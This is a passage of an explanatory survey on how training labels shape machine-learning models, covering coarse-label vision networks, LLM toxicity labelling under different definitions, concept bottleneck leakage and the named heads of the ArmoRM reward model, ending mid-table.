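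For one comparison, Mehta and Bonner derived four categories from a network trained with 1,000 labels and trained a new network on just those four. The categories overlapped in the original network, and the researchers describe them as present there but not what organises it. In the new network, the same categories formed separate regions. The two types of network still differed in how well they matched brain activity after the researchers reduced both to their main directions of variation, so the new arrangement was not a simplified copy of the old one.

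The researchers ranked pairs of pictures by how differently a network responded to the two pictures, did the same for brain activity, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. Networks trained with as few as eight categories matched or exceeded the 1,000-category network in their agreement with higher visual areas in humans and macaques. They also agreed better with human judgments of similarity, collected in about 4.7 million trials where people picked the odd one out of three pictures. On this measure, the coarsely trained networks outperformed every other model in the comparison, including some trained on far more data.

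The choice of coarse categories mattered. When Mehta and Bonner split the pictures by raw pixel values, such as brightness, the networks matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did. The categories that worked came from networks already trained on ImageNet's labels or on captions and other signals, so some of that earlier training presumably reached the new networks through the coarse labels. The researchers found similar trends with hand-made categories and with broad categories from WordNet, which limits this worry, although people chose those categories too. Agreement with human judgments of similarity is also different from accuracy, and a network that has learned only eight broad categories can't identify a dog's breed.

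### Training without labels

Self-supervised training uses no category labels. The network learns from a task that a program can construct from the pictures. In contrastive training, it has to give similar activations to two altered versions of one picture and different activations to other pictures. A masked autoencoder has to fill in missing parts of a picture.

*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) grouped objects by their activations in different networks and compared the groups with broad human categories. Contrastive networks matched the human categories about as well as networks trained on labels, and extra training on labels improved the match only slightly. Masked autoencoders matched them poorly, even after this extra training. Broad categories can therefore emerge without labels, depending on the training task.

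A network trained without labels may still depend on them indirectly. ImageNet's pictures were collected by category, so the categories affect what a network learns even if it trains on the pictures alone. Testing for this would require training a network on pictures that weren't collected by category.

### How labels stretch distances near a boundary

Mehta and Bonner's networks moved categories apart when they had labels for them. People who have learned two categories can tell two similar things apart more easily if the things fall on opposite sides of the category boundary, an effect known as categorical perception. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) present a mathematical theory that explains why a network trained on category labels should develop the same pattern and predicts where the separation should be greatest.

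They begin with the usual loss for classifiers and prove that minimising it also maximises the information that the network's activations contain about the category. In large networks, this requires activations that are most sensitive where the category is changing fastest. For inputs that vary along a single dimension x, the standard measure of how fast it is changing is the Fisher information:

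F(x) = Σ P′(y | x)² / P(y | x)

P(y | x) is the probability of category y at point x, P′ is the slope of that probability, and the sum runs over the categories. Suppose there are two categories and the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). F(x) is then the product of the two probabilities. At the boundary, x = 0, both probabilities are 0.5, so F is 0.25. At x = 3 they are about 0.95 and 0.05, and F, calculated from the unrounded values, is about 0.045. Distances between activations grow with the square root of F, so the same small change in the input should move the activations more than twice as far at the boundary as at x = 3.

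The stretching is greatest slightly to one side of the boundary if one category is more varied than the other. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal checked their predictions on artificial data and on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the trained networks' sensitivity largely followed the theory. The theory describes a network that has learned as well as possible from the full distribution of inputs, so a real network trained with few or inconsistent labels may deviate from it.

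If the theory holds more generally, moving the boundary between labels also moves the region where the model discriminates finely. A classifier that learned to recognise protests of at least three people should represent gatherings of two and four people very differently, and gatherings of 48 and 52 almost identically. With a threshold of 50, the reverse should be true. An auditor who can see the activations but not the training labels could look for the boundary by changing an input in small, equal steps and noting where the activations change most.

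### Do all models converge on the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different designs and training tasks are coming to represent data in increasingly similar ways. As vision models and language models grow, their representations increasingly place the same items close together. The paper proposes that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. If so, labels would matter much less, because a large enough model would arrive at much the same representation whatever labels its developers used.

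*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) later narrowed the claim, reporting that better models are more alike on only one measure, the overlap between nearest neighbours. To calculate it, a researcher lists the items closest to a given item in each model, say the nearest ten, and counts how many appear on both lists. Two models can share many neighbours and still differ in how far apart they place items, or in which broad groups they place close together.

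Agreement between models can also arise by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises the implication that part of the apparent convergence may reflect the growing number of possible random or spurious correlations. The choice of layers could cause this. Comparing two 12-layer models involves 144 pairs of layers, while comparing two 48-layer models involves 2,304. If a researcher reports only the best match, larger models will tend to look more alike even if nothing else has changed. A fair test needs a baseline for chance, similar to the shuffled labels in a probe's control task. The researcher can get one by scrambling which item in one model corresponds to which in the other and measuring how much agreement is left.

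*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a philosophy paper, accepts that different models share a structure of meanings, but rejects the inference that they are converging on an external truth. It describes Huh and colleagues' ideal representation as one in which the closeness of two events reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Such a representation contains useful information about the world, but it would not correct a model's shortcuts. Two models could learn the same association between chest drains and collapsed lungs, and both could miss a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* likewise concludes that measuring similarity can't settle what a model represents, and recommends examining how the model uses its representations in tasks.

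The retraining experiments suggest a more limited version of the hypothesis. Networks trained on different labels share some structure because they learn from the same pictures, as the ten clusters in Yang and colleagues' network show. But Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels and got a measurably different organisation. Their comparison is better evidence about the effect of labels than a survey of published models, which differ in many ways and may have learned from some of the same data.

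Even complete convergence between models' representations would not determine where a classifier's boundaries lie. Two models could represent the size of a demonstration identically but label it differently because their developers defined "protest" differently.

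## Language models that label toxic text by their own definition

Researchers and online platforms now use large language models to label text in bulk, and they often assume that the model will apply the definition in the prompt. Toxicity, an umbrella term for hateful, abusive or insulting language, is a hard test of this assumption because people disagree about what it covers and the model has already learned some meaning of the word from its training data.

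### Annotators disagree in patterned ways

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate them as more racist (0.53). Participants with more traditional values tended to find the swearing more offensive, but this correlation was weaker (0.25).

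In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Conservative raters tended to find posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the raters' own race made no significant difference to these ratings.

A majority vote hides such patterns. Suppose two posts each get two votes for "toxic" and four against. The "toxic" votes come from a white conservative and a white liberal on one post, and from both Black raters on the other. Both posts are labelled "not toxic", and the difference is lost from the merged dataset. In a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) criticise the wider habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise.

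Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their personal opinions, whereas many dataset makers give annotators a detailed definition, which may reduce the variation in ratings. Sap and colleagues also compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. For the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators with stronger racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators with weaker ones (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call this part of their work a pilot study.

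Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are now moving from Perspective API to language models that apply a written policy. The policy's wording therefore matters more than it did when annotators' votes determined what counted as toxic.

### Unclear criteria and overlapping categories

Some disagreement comes from the written rules. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find faulty rules before anyone merges votes into final labels. The dataset's designers first break each category into yes-or-no criteria. Several annotators then answer every criterion for every sentence, and the designers look for two problems.

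The first problem is an unstable criterion. For each criterion, the designers look only at sentences for which at least one annotator answered yes, because unanimous "no" votes would make a rare criterion look clearer than it is. With five annotators, a 3–2 split either way is a near-tie, and a criterion with many near-ties probably has an unclear boundary. The second problem is overlap, when one sentence meets criteria from two categories that are supposed to exclude each other. Annotators may then agree about everything in the sentence and still choose different labels.

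Rair and colleagues tried this with five language models, which sorted 4,699 sentences from commercial documents by the kind of reason each gave for buying something. The criterion "mandatory requirement" produced near-ties in 38.2% of the relevant sentences, perhaps because the rules did not specify whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required. "Perceived quality" produced near-ties in only 23.3%. Of the 1,951 sentences that met any criterion, 44.6% fell into at least two categories.

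A clearer definition may fix an unstable criterion, but when categories overlap, annotators need either a rule about which one takes priority or permission to give several labels. In a toxicity dataset, for example, annotators might agree that a post both insults a player and attacks a religion. Rewording the criteria would not settle which single label the post should get.

Five human experts also labelled a subset of the sentences. They split most often (37.5%) over the same pair of categories that overlapped most in the models' answers. That is encouraging, but there were only three pairs to compare, and the order of the other two was reversed. The method also can't distinguish an unclear criterion from a clear one that people disagree about. Sap and colleagues' raters would probably split almost evenly on whether many posts are racist, however carefully someone defined the term. A panel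 of language models trained on similar text might show none of that disagreement.

### Comparing a model's definition with the dataset's

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, examined what happens when a model's own concept of toxicity differs from the one in the prompt. They tested nine language models on five main datasets: two of tweets and one each of online game chat, comments on Fox News articles, and forum comments (Jigsaw). Each model labelled 1,000 randomly sampled texts from each dataset.

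The datasets define their categories differently. One of the Twitter datasets counts hatred or insults based on attributes such as race or religion, and explicitly excludes other insults. Jigsaw counts any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a plain-language account by the same researchers, gives the example "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in a game but is not hate speech.

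To estimate how close a model's concept is to a dataset's, Casanova and colleagues introduced Definition-Specific Familiarity (DSF):

1. Ask the model to describe in its own words what content qualifies as, say, toxic.
2. Use a sentence encoder to turn this description and the dataset's definition into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
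3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with five other encoders and average the six results.

For embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the embeddings were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

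A sixth dataset, a version of Jigsaw designed to reduce bias against identity groups, brought the total to 54 pairs of a model and a dataset. Across these pairs, DSF correlated at 0.74 with accuracy when the prompt contained no definition. Much of this correlation came from differences between datasets. Jigsaw, for example, had the lowest average DSF and the lowest accuracy of the main five. Casanova and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which in effect subtracts each dataset's average from its DSF scores and accuracies before comparing them. The partial correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so within a dataset, models whose descriptions were closer to the dataset's definition tended to label more accurately.

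Memorisation does not seem to explain this. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a text and measured how well its continuation matched the rest. On three such measures, the partial correlation with accuracy was slightly negative (−0.15 to −0.19).

### How much the familiarity measure shows

A correlation of 0.41 corresponds to about 17% of the variation in accuracy within datasets. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Casanova and colleagues tried several versions of DSF and chose the one that correlated best with performance as their main measure. Testing it on new models and datasets would give a fairer estimate. On two tasks unrelated to toxicity, detecting irony and detecting subjective sentences, the partial correlation was 0.34, but this is based on only 18 pairs.

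The calculation also removes average differences between datasets but not between models. A generally more capable model might both write a fuller definition and label more accurately, without one causing the other. Subtracting each model's average as well would test for this. A supplementary analysis that allowed for differences between models still found a positive association, but it covered only two models and ten pairs.

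DSF also relies on a model's description of its own concept, which may not match how the model labels text. Sentence encoders may give similar embeddings to definitions that draw very different boundaries, such as "insults aimed at a protected group" and "insults, whether or not aimed at a protected group", which share most of their words. A more direct test would have the model label pairs of posts that differ only in whether the insult mentions a protected group. But DSF needs no labelled texts, so a researcher can use it to choose promising models before paying for annotation.

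### Rescue and corruption rates

If a model's own concept is wrong for a task, the obvious remedy is a better prompt. Casanova and colleagues measured how well this works by comparing each new prompt with a zero-shot prompt, which gave only the name of the category. They used two rates:

rescue rate = share of zero-shot errors that the new prompt corrects

corruption rate = share of correct zero-shot labels that the new prompt makes wrong

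For example, the nine models on average labeled 803 of every 1,000 texts correctly without a definition and 197 incorrectly. With the dataset's own definition in the prompt, they labeled 820 correctly, and 113 labels changed. There are only two possible labels, so every change either corrects an error or creates one. The gain of 17 must come from 65 corrections and 48 new errors. The rescue rate is therefore 65/197, or 33%, and the corruption rate is 48/803, or 6%.

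Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, but that net gain doesn't show most of the changes. Correct labels outnumber errors by about four to one here, so a corruption rate a quarter of the rescue rate would cancel the gain. With one borrowed definition, Mistral-Small-24B, the easiest model to correct, fixed 73.7% of its errors but got 21.0% of its previously correct labels wrong, the highest figure for any model.

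Casanova and colleagues report an overall rescue rate of 34.8%, so nearly two-thirds of zero-shot errors remained. They present this as the effect of adding definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts. However, they say a follow-up check used the same method, and their account of that check includes prompts with wrong definitions. The 34.8% therefore probably does not measure the effect of better prompts alone, although the figures for correct definitions imply a similar rate of 33%.

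The models' high-confidence errors were the hardest to correct. Each model output a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its label. Prompts corrected 51.8% of errors with confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. Casanova and colleagues call this decision stickiness.

They also tried correcting six of the models in three steps, adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. Together, the steps corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones. The models could see their previous answers at each step, and the first step corrected only 7.5%. Seeing an earlier answer may make a model more likely to repeat it. If so, it would be better to apply a revised definition in a new conversation.

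### Swapping the definition

An auditor can also give the model a definition that is wrong for the dataset and see whether the model applies it. Casanova and colleagues did this with six definitions, five from their main datasets and one from another collection of game chat. In the table, bias is the error, in percentage points, in the share of texts labelled toxic. A negative figure means the model labelled too few texts toxic. The definitions are ordered roughly from narrow to broad.

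| Definition in the prompt | Labels changed from zero-shot | Bias | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 11.3% | reference | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Twitter hate speech | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| GameTox toxicity | 15.4% | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| OLID offensive language | 10.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity (Jigsaw) | 9.2% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
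| Gaming toxicity | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The definitions had some effect on the models' labels. The two narrow ones, which require an attack on someone's identity, led to too few toxic labels, and the broad ones led to too many. Some labels would change if a researcher only reworded a definition, so Mamaev and colleagues measure a paraphrase floor. But rewording alone would not explain why the narrow and broad definitions led to opposite errors.

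Stated confidence changed little when the definition was wrong. It averaged 87.0% with no definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with wrong ones. A model can be sure that a post meets a definition without having any information about whether the definition suits the project. As Casanova and colleagues point out, stated confidence seems to express certainty given the instructions, so researchers can't use it to tell whether they supplied the wrong definition.

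Repeating the prompt won't reveal that a model is using its own definition. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), models generally gave highly consistent answers over three runs, whether or not they were given a definition.

Casanova and colleagues also report that a wrong definition can beat the right one, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The Fox News definition reached an average accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 82.0% for the datasets' own definitions, but the two averages cover different texts. The first leaves out the Fox News comments, because the Fox News definition is not wrong for them, and those comments were the second-hardest of the five datasets.

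The conclusion that the definition matters more than the choice of model also needs qualifying. For Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which wrong definition the prompt contained, while switching models changed accuracy by about five points on average. On the other four datasets, the range across wrong definitions was only about six to eight points.

### Why errors may persist

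If a model keeps its label after reading a better definition, it may be following its own concept, or its label may be right. The researchers counted every disagreement with the dataset as an error, but the dataset's labels come from annotators who disagree with one another. As in the medical audits, the reference labels limit what an audit can show. Suppose a model makes 200 apparent errors, and in 80 of them the dataset's label contradicts the dataset's own definition. If the model then followed that definition perfectly, it would correct only 120 of them, a rescue rate of 60%.

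Casanova and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using the version of Jigsaw designed to reduce bias. Rescue rates were between 24.9% and 38.2%, much the same as before. This makes one known bias an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how many labels in either version fit the written definition. Having several people relabel the uncorrected errors using that definition would help show which errors came from the models and which from faulty labels.

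Missing context may also be a cause. Many of the texts on which models had very low confidence were single words from game chat, such as "noob" or "bot". No definition can show whether a player meant such a word as an insult or a joke.

In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama and the newer Gemma-4-31B classified reports of political violence using the same instructions. Both did worst on the category "other", which the paper takes as a sign of a shared source of error. Faulty instructions or reference labels could explain the pattern, but so could similar training data.

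### When prompts do move the boundary

Casanova and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. None is among the strongest models of 2026, and it is still unknown whether newer ones follow definitions more closely. Larger models in the study were not consistently easier to correct.

Some prompts make even older models more accurate. On the irony and subjectivity tasks, definitions raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, while a few labelled examples raised it to 78.8% and corrected 45.0% of errors. For toxicity, examples raised accuracy slightly less than definitions did.

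Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, found larger changes in models' decisions about hate speech. They asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whether a platform should remove or allow each of 500 posts, first without a policy and then with one. A permissive policy, under which only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics should be removed, changed 50.9% of Llama's "remove" decisions and 73.4% of Mistral's to "allow". A strict policy against slurs and offensive content changed 48.0% of Llama's "allow" decisions and 58.1% of Mistral's to "remove".

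These figures probably understate how well the models followed the policies. Barreto and colleagues treated every earlier removal as a conflict with the permissive policy, although a post that explicitly dehumanises a group should be removed under either policy. The set contained 150 posts labelled as hate speech, so much of the apparent resistance may have been correct. Similarly, leaving harmless posts up under the strict policy may have been correct.

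In a harder test, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set definitions against category names. For *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, they shuffled the definitions in instructions for labelling political texts, so that "rally" might come with the definition of "march". For news reports of protests, Mistral-7B gave the label that matched the shuffled definition in 10.8% of cases and the original label in 55.8%. On two other datasets, it also chose the original label more often than the one matching the shuffled definition. Additional training on the original labels made both models tested more likely to choose those labels, but it reliably helped them follow the shuffled definitions in only one of six combinations of model and dataset.

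The test separates the influence of a label's name from that of its definition. The two normally agree, and nobody would write such instructions in practice. Casanova and colleagues' definitions were all plausible meanings of "toxic" or "hateful", and the models' labels shifted towards them. When a definition contradicts the name, the name seems to have more influence. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had found that models also did worse when uninformative labels replaced the names. An auditor can use such labels to estimate how much a model's accuracy depends on the name and how much on the definition.

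When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on examples in the prompt, the models' predictions shifted towards the new labels. The models followed the shuffled definitions much more often when the examples matched them. A platform with an unusual definition of toxicity should therefore include examples labelled by that definition, and check that older examples in its prompts do not contradict it.

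Even a well-chosen definition is not enough to label some posts correctly. Chance and Chang tested how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. No system's labels reliably matched the communities' own judgments, and all the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Chance and Chang argue that correcting these failures takes contextual judgment that a definition in the prompt can't provide. Sap and colleagues had found that human raters also differ, with more conservative raters judging posts containing one such word to be significantly more racist. A model trained on those raters' labels would learn to make the same mistake, and the policy's author would still have to decide whose reading of the word should count.

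## Models that report named attributes: birds and reward scores

A toxicity label comes without reasons, but some models output named properties along with their final answer, such as "black wings" for a bird or "helpfulness" for a chatbot's response. Readers may take these properties for the reasons behind the answer. The models learn these perceptual reports from labels too, so what the reports mean depends on what the labels recorded.

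### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a network with two stages. The first stage, g, predicts attributes that people have named. The second, f, predicts the class from those attributes alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the picture, g(x) is the list of attribute scores and ŷ is the predicted class. The attributes form a bottleneck because f has no other access to the picture. A person who sees a wrong attribute can correct it and rerun f.

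There are three ways to train the two stages:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the attribute labels, and f learns to predict the class from the true attribute labels. In use, f receives g's predictions instead.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, then f learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the class loss plus λ times the attribute loss. With λ near zero, this is an ordinary classifier, and nothing ties its middle layer to the attributes.

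Koh and colleagues tested all three on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary network has no attribute outputs, so they trained linear probes to predict the attributes from its activations.

| Training | Species errors | Attribute errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probes) |

Only about one attribute label in ten is "present", so a model that always answered "absent" would have an attribute error of roughly 10%.

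### Where the bird attributes came from

The photographs come from a public dataset of 11,788 images with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Some workers might call a belly red and others rufous (reddish-brown), so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

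The dataset also records which parts of each bird are visible, but the researchers did not use this in training. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch is therefore still labelled "black wings". The researchers acknowledge that hidden parts, and differences between sexes and ages, make some labels wrong, but they consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset.

The vote can also remove a visible property. If 45% of the annotations for a species were "red belly" and another 45% were "rufous belly", neither would have a majority, so the species would be recorded with neither attribute, although nearly everyone saw a reddish belly.

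Under this annotation rule, two photographs of the same species always have the same attribute labels. A network could get every label right by recognising the species from any feature, even the background, and producing that species' list of attributes. A network that reported only visible parts would be marked wrong whenever a labelled part, such as a wing, was hidden. Training therefore rewards the network for reporting that birds of this species usually have black wings, although the output's name suggests that it describes the particular bird in the photograph.

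A network trained on these labels could also reduce its loss by learning to detect the attributes themselves, such as black wings, because many species share each one. If the held-out photographs also have species-level labels, a low attribute error doesn't show which method the network uses.

Koh and colleagues' other dataset contains 36,369 knee X-rays, each labeled separately. Radiologists graded ten features of arthritis, such as bone spurs, but they assessed most of them only in participants who had at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some visit. The researchers recorded zero for everyone else, so a zero for bone spurs can mean that nobody checked for them.

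### Does "wing pattern" depend on the wing?

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for single attributes. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, whether the training was joint or independent. For "leg color", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a similar mismatch. It also reports that attributes with similar scores often had similar maps, including brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill in one example. A network that recognised the species and inferred the attributes from it would produce such maps.

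This evidence is suggestive at best. It consists largely of example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves doubt that existing saliency methods suit these networks. One method they used, integrated gradients, tends to show the input's shape whatever the network has learned. An auditor could test the dependence more directly by recolouring or covering the wing and checking whether the wing scores change while the others stay the same.

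Koh and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on the backgrounds of the pictures. They cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds between species for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck networks between 48.2% and 49.6%. According to the researchers, the bottleneck networks did better because species with the same attribute appeared against different backgrounds, which weakened the link between background and attribute. These networks still got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice the rate on the original photographs. Either the backgrounds affected the attribute scores as well, or cut-out birds are harder to recognise.

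### Scores that contain more than their attribute

An attribute score can also leak information about the class beyond the attribute it names. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this leakage by training networks on the knee X-rays with only one attribute each and comparing them with a model that received the radiologists' true value for that attribute. The models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the table gives the typical size of their errors (the root mean square error) on that scale.

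| Model | One attribute | All ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint network did almost as well with one attribute as with ten, and much better than the model given that attribute's true value. Its single score must therefore contain other information about severity, which joint training rewards it for including. For birds, the researchers also measured how much each attribute mattered to the predicted species and compared this with the attribute's importance in a model that received true values. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential network and 0.24 for the joint one.

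They consider the sequential network's errors similar to those of the model with true values, but the sequential network's errors were lower for nine of the ten attributes and equal for the other. This could be harmless, since a network's score can express finer differences in bone spurs than a radiologist's whole-number grade. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that sequential training can also leak unrelated information.

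Researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two attributes, "is 4" and "is 5". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true labels would give 50% accuracy, because they were "no" to both attributes for every picture, but the scores gave 69%. The "is 4" score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary for "4", and that distance differs between a 9 and a 0, for example. The score was strongly correlated (−0.72) with a picture's position along the main direction in which the pictures vary, and that position predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

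Leakage is worse when an important attribute is missing from the list. In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, but the network had attributes for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, their true labels determine the class; otherwise, it depends on the third number. Half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones are therefore undecided, so a quarter of the comparisons between a positive and a negative case are ties, and the best possible AUC from the two true labels is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A jointly trained network reached 0.999. Its two scores contained information about the third number, although they were named after only the first two.

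Such scores can mislead anyone who uses them to explain a class. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a score named "increased tremors" that predicts Parkinson's disease well. That success would not show that tremors themselves predict the disease, because the score might also contain information about other symptoms.

### Correcting attributes by hand

Koh and colleagues also tested whether replacing predicted attributes with true ones improves the final prediction. For the knee X-rays, correcting two attributes reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, independent training gave the best result, presumably because its second stage had learned from true values.

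Correction can also fail. In a jointly trained network with a low weight on the attributes (λ = 0.01), entering the true values slightly increased the error. Its second stage had learned to use scores that did not match their names. Correction also worked less well with a linear second stage, even though accuracy before correction was similar. An auditor therefore can't infer from accuracy alone that corrections will work.

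For birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and needed to correct several such groups for a large improvement. They took the correct values from the species-level labels, except that they set attributes of hidden parts to "absent". Whoever supplies these values in effect already knows the species, and each correct value helps to identify it. Koh and colleagues call the results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

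These tests cover only the second stage. If changing "black wings" to "white wings" changes the predicted species, the prediction depends on the wing-color score, but that score may not depend on the bird's wings.

### Proposed repairs

As a remedy, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) recommends labelling each image separately and marking an attribute as present only if it is visible. This removes the false labels for hidden wings, but a network may still infer one attribute from another. The paper cites evidence that these networks tend to learn combinations of attributes that occur together in the training data.

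Another option is to change how the model is trained. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods to achieve the model's aims. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) also says that independent training keeps attributes closest to their human meaning, but that it tends to be less accurate because the second stage never sees noisy predictions in training. The paper presents sequential training as a compromise that reduces leakage, though the digit experiment shows that some leakage can remain.

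Mahinpei and colleagues tried several other remedies. Adding an unlabelled output for the missing attribute didn't work, because the output did not consistently learn that attribute. Making the outputs uncorrelated didn't work either, because uncorrelated outputs can still contain information about each other. Rounding the scores to yes or no is not a complete solution, because many yes-or-no answers can still describe a picture in detail. They recommend checking whether the scores predict the class better than yes-or-no values do. If so, the list of attributes may need revising.

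Many newer models need no attribute annotations. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), they mostly rely on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. This avoids the species-level vote, but a score for "black wings" depends on what CLIP has learned about those words. If captions that mention crows often mention black wings, the score could again reflect the species.

### A reward model with 19 named outputs

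Reward models score a chatbot's responses, and developers train the chatbot to earn higher scores. Most reward models give a single number, which can hide a preference for long responses, for example. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, or heads, many named after qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

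ArmoRM builds on an earlier reward model, a version of the language model Llama-3 8B that gives each response a single score. For each prompt and response, the network produces a list of activations, h. Head k multiplies them by its own weights:

rₖ = wₖ · h

Wang and colleagues fitted the heads' weights to ratings from eight datasets and left the rest of the network unchanged, so each head is a linear probe. Most heads' scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. A second, small network then sets each head's weight in the final score for a given prompt, and the final score is the weighted sum.

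In the model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the heads have names such as "helpsteer-helpfulness", "ultrafeedback-helpfulness" and "beavertails-is_safe". The first part of each name is the dataset that supplied the ratings. Two heads predict helpfulness because two datasets rated it, each in its own way. The UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4, so the honesty head trained on them predicts how GPT-4 would have rated a response's honesty.

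Other researchers lose these distinctions when they shorten the names. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains language models on pairs of ArmoRM's heads, calls the heads "honesty", "verbosity" and "safety", and uses individual heads to evaluate the result. A higher honesty score in such an experiment means only that the head predicts a higher rating.

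The weights can also be hard to interpret. In an example from the documentation, the prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the head with the largest weight is "code-complexity". The network that sets the weights learned only from pairs of responses in which one was labeled as better, and this training doesn't require it to favor heads whose names suit the prompt.

### An informal audit of the heads

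*Do Reward Models Encode What Their Labels Claim?* (2026) tests the heads individually. It is a single informal study submitted to the online forum LessWrong, whose automated system rejected it under a rule against text written or edited by a language model. The author has published the code.

The main test counts how often a head gives the higher score to the response people preferred in a pair. The author took 800 pairs from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had chosen either the more helpful or the less harmful response. Other pairs came from HelpSteer2, in which people rated each response for five qualities. In the targeted pairs, the two responses differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others.

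| Head | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

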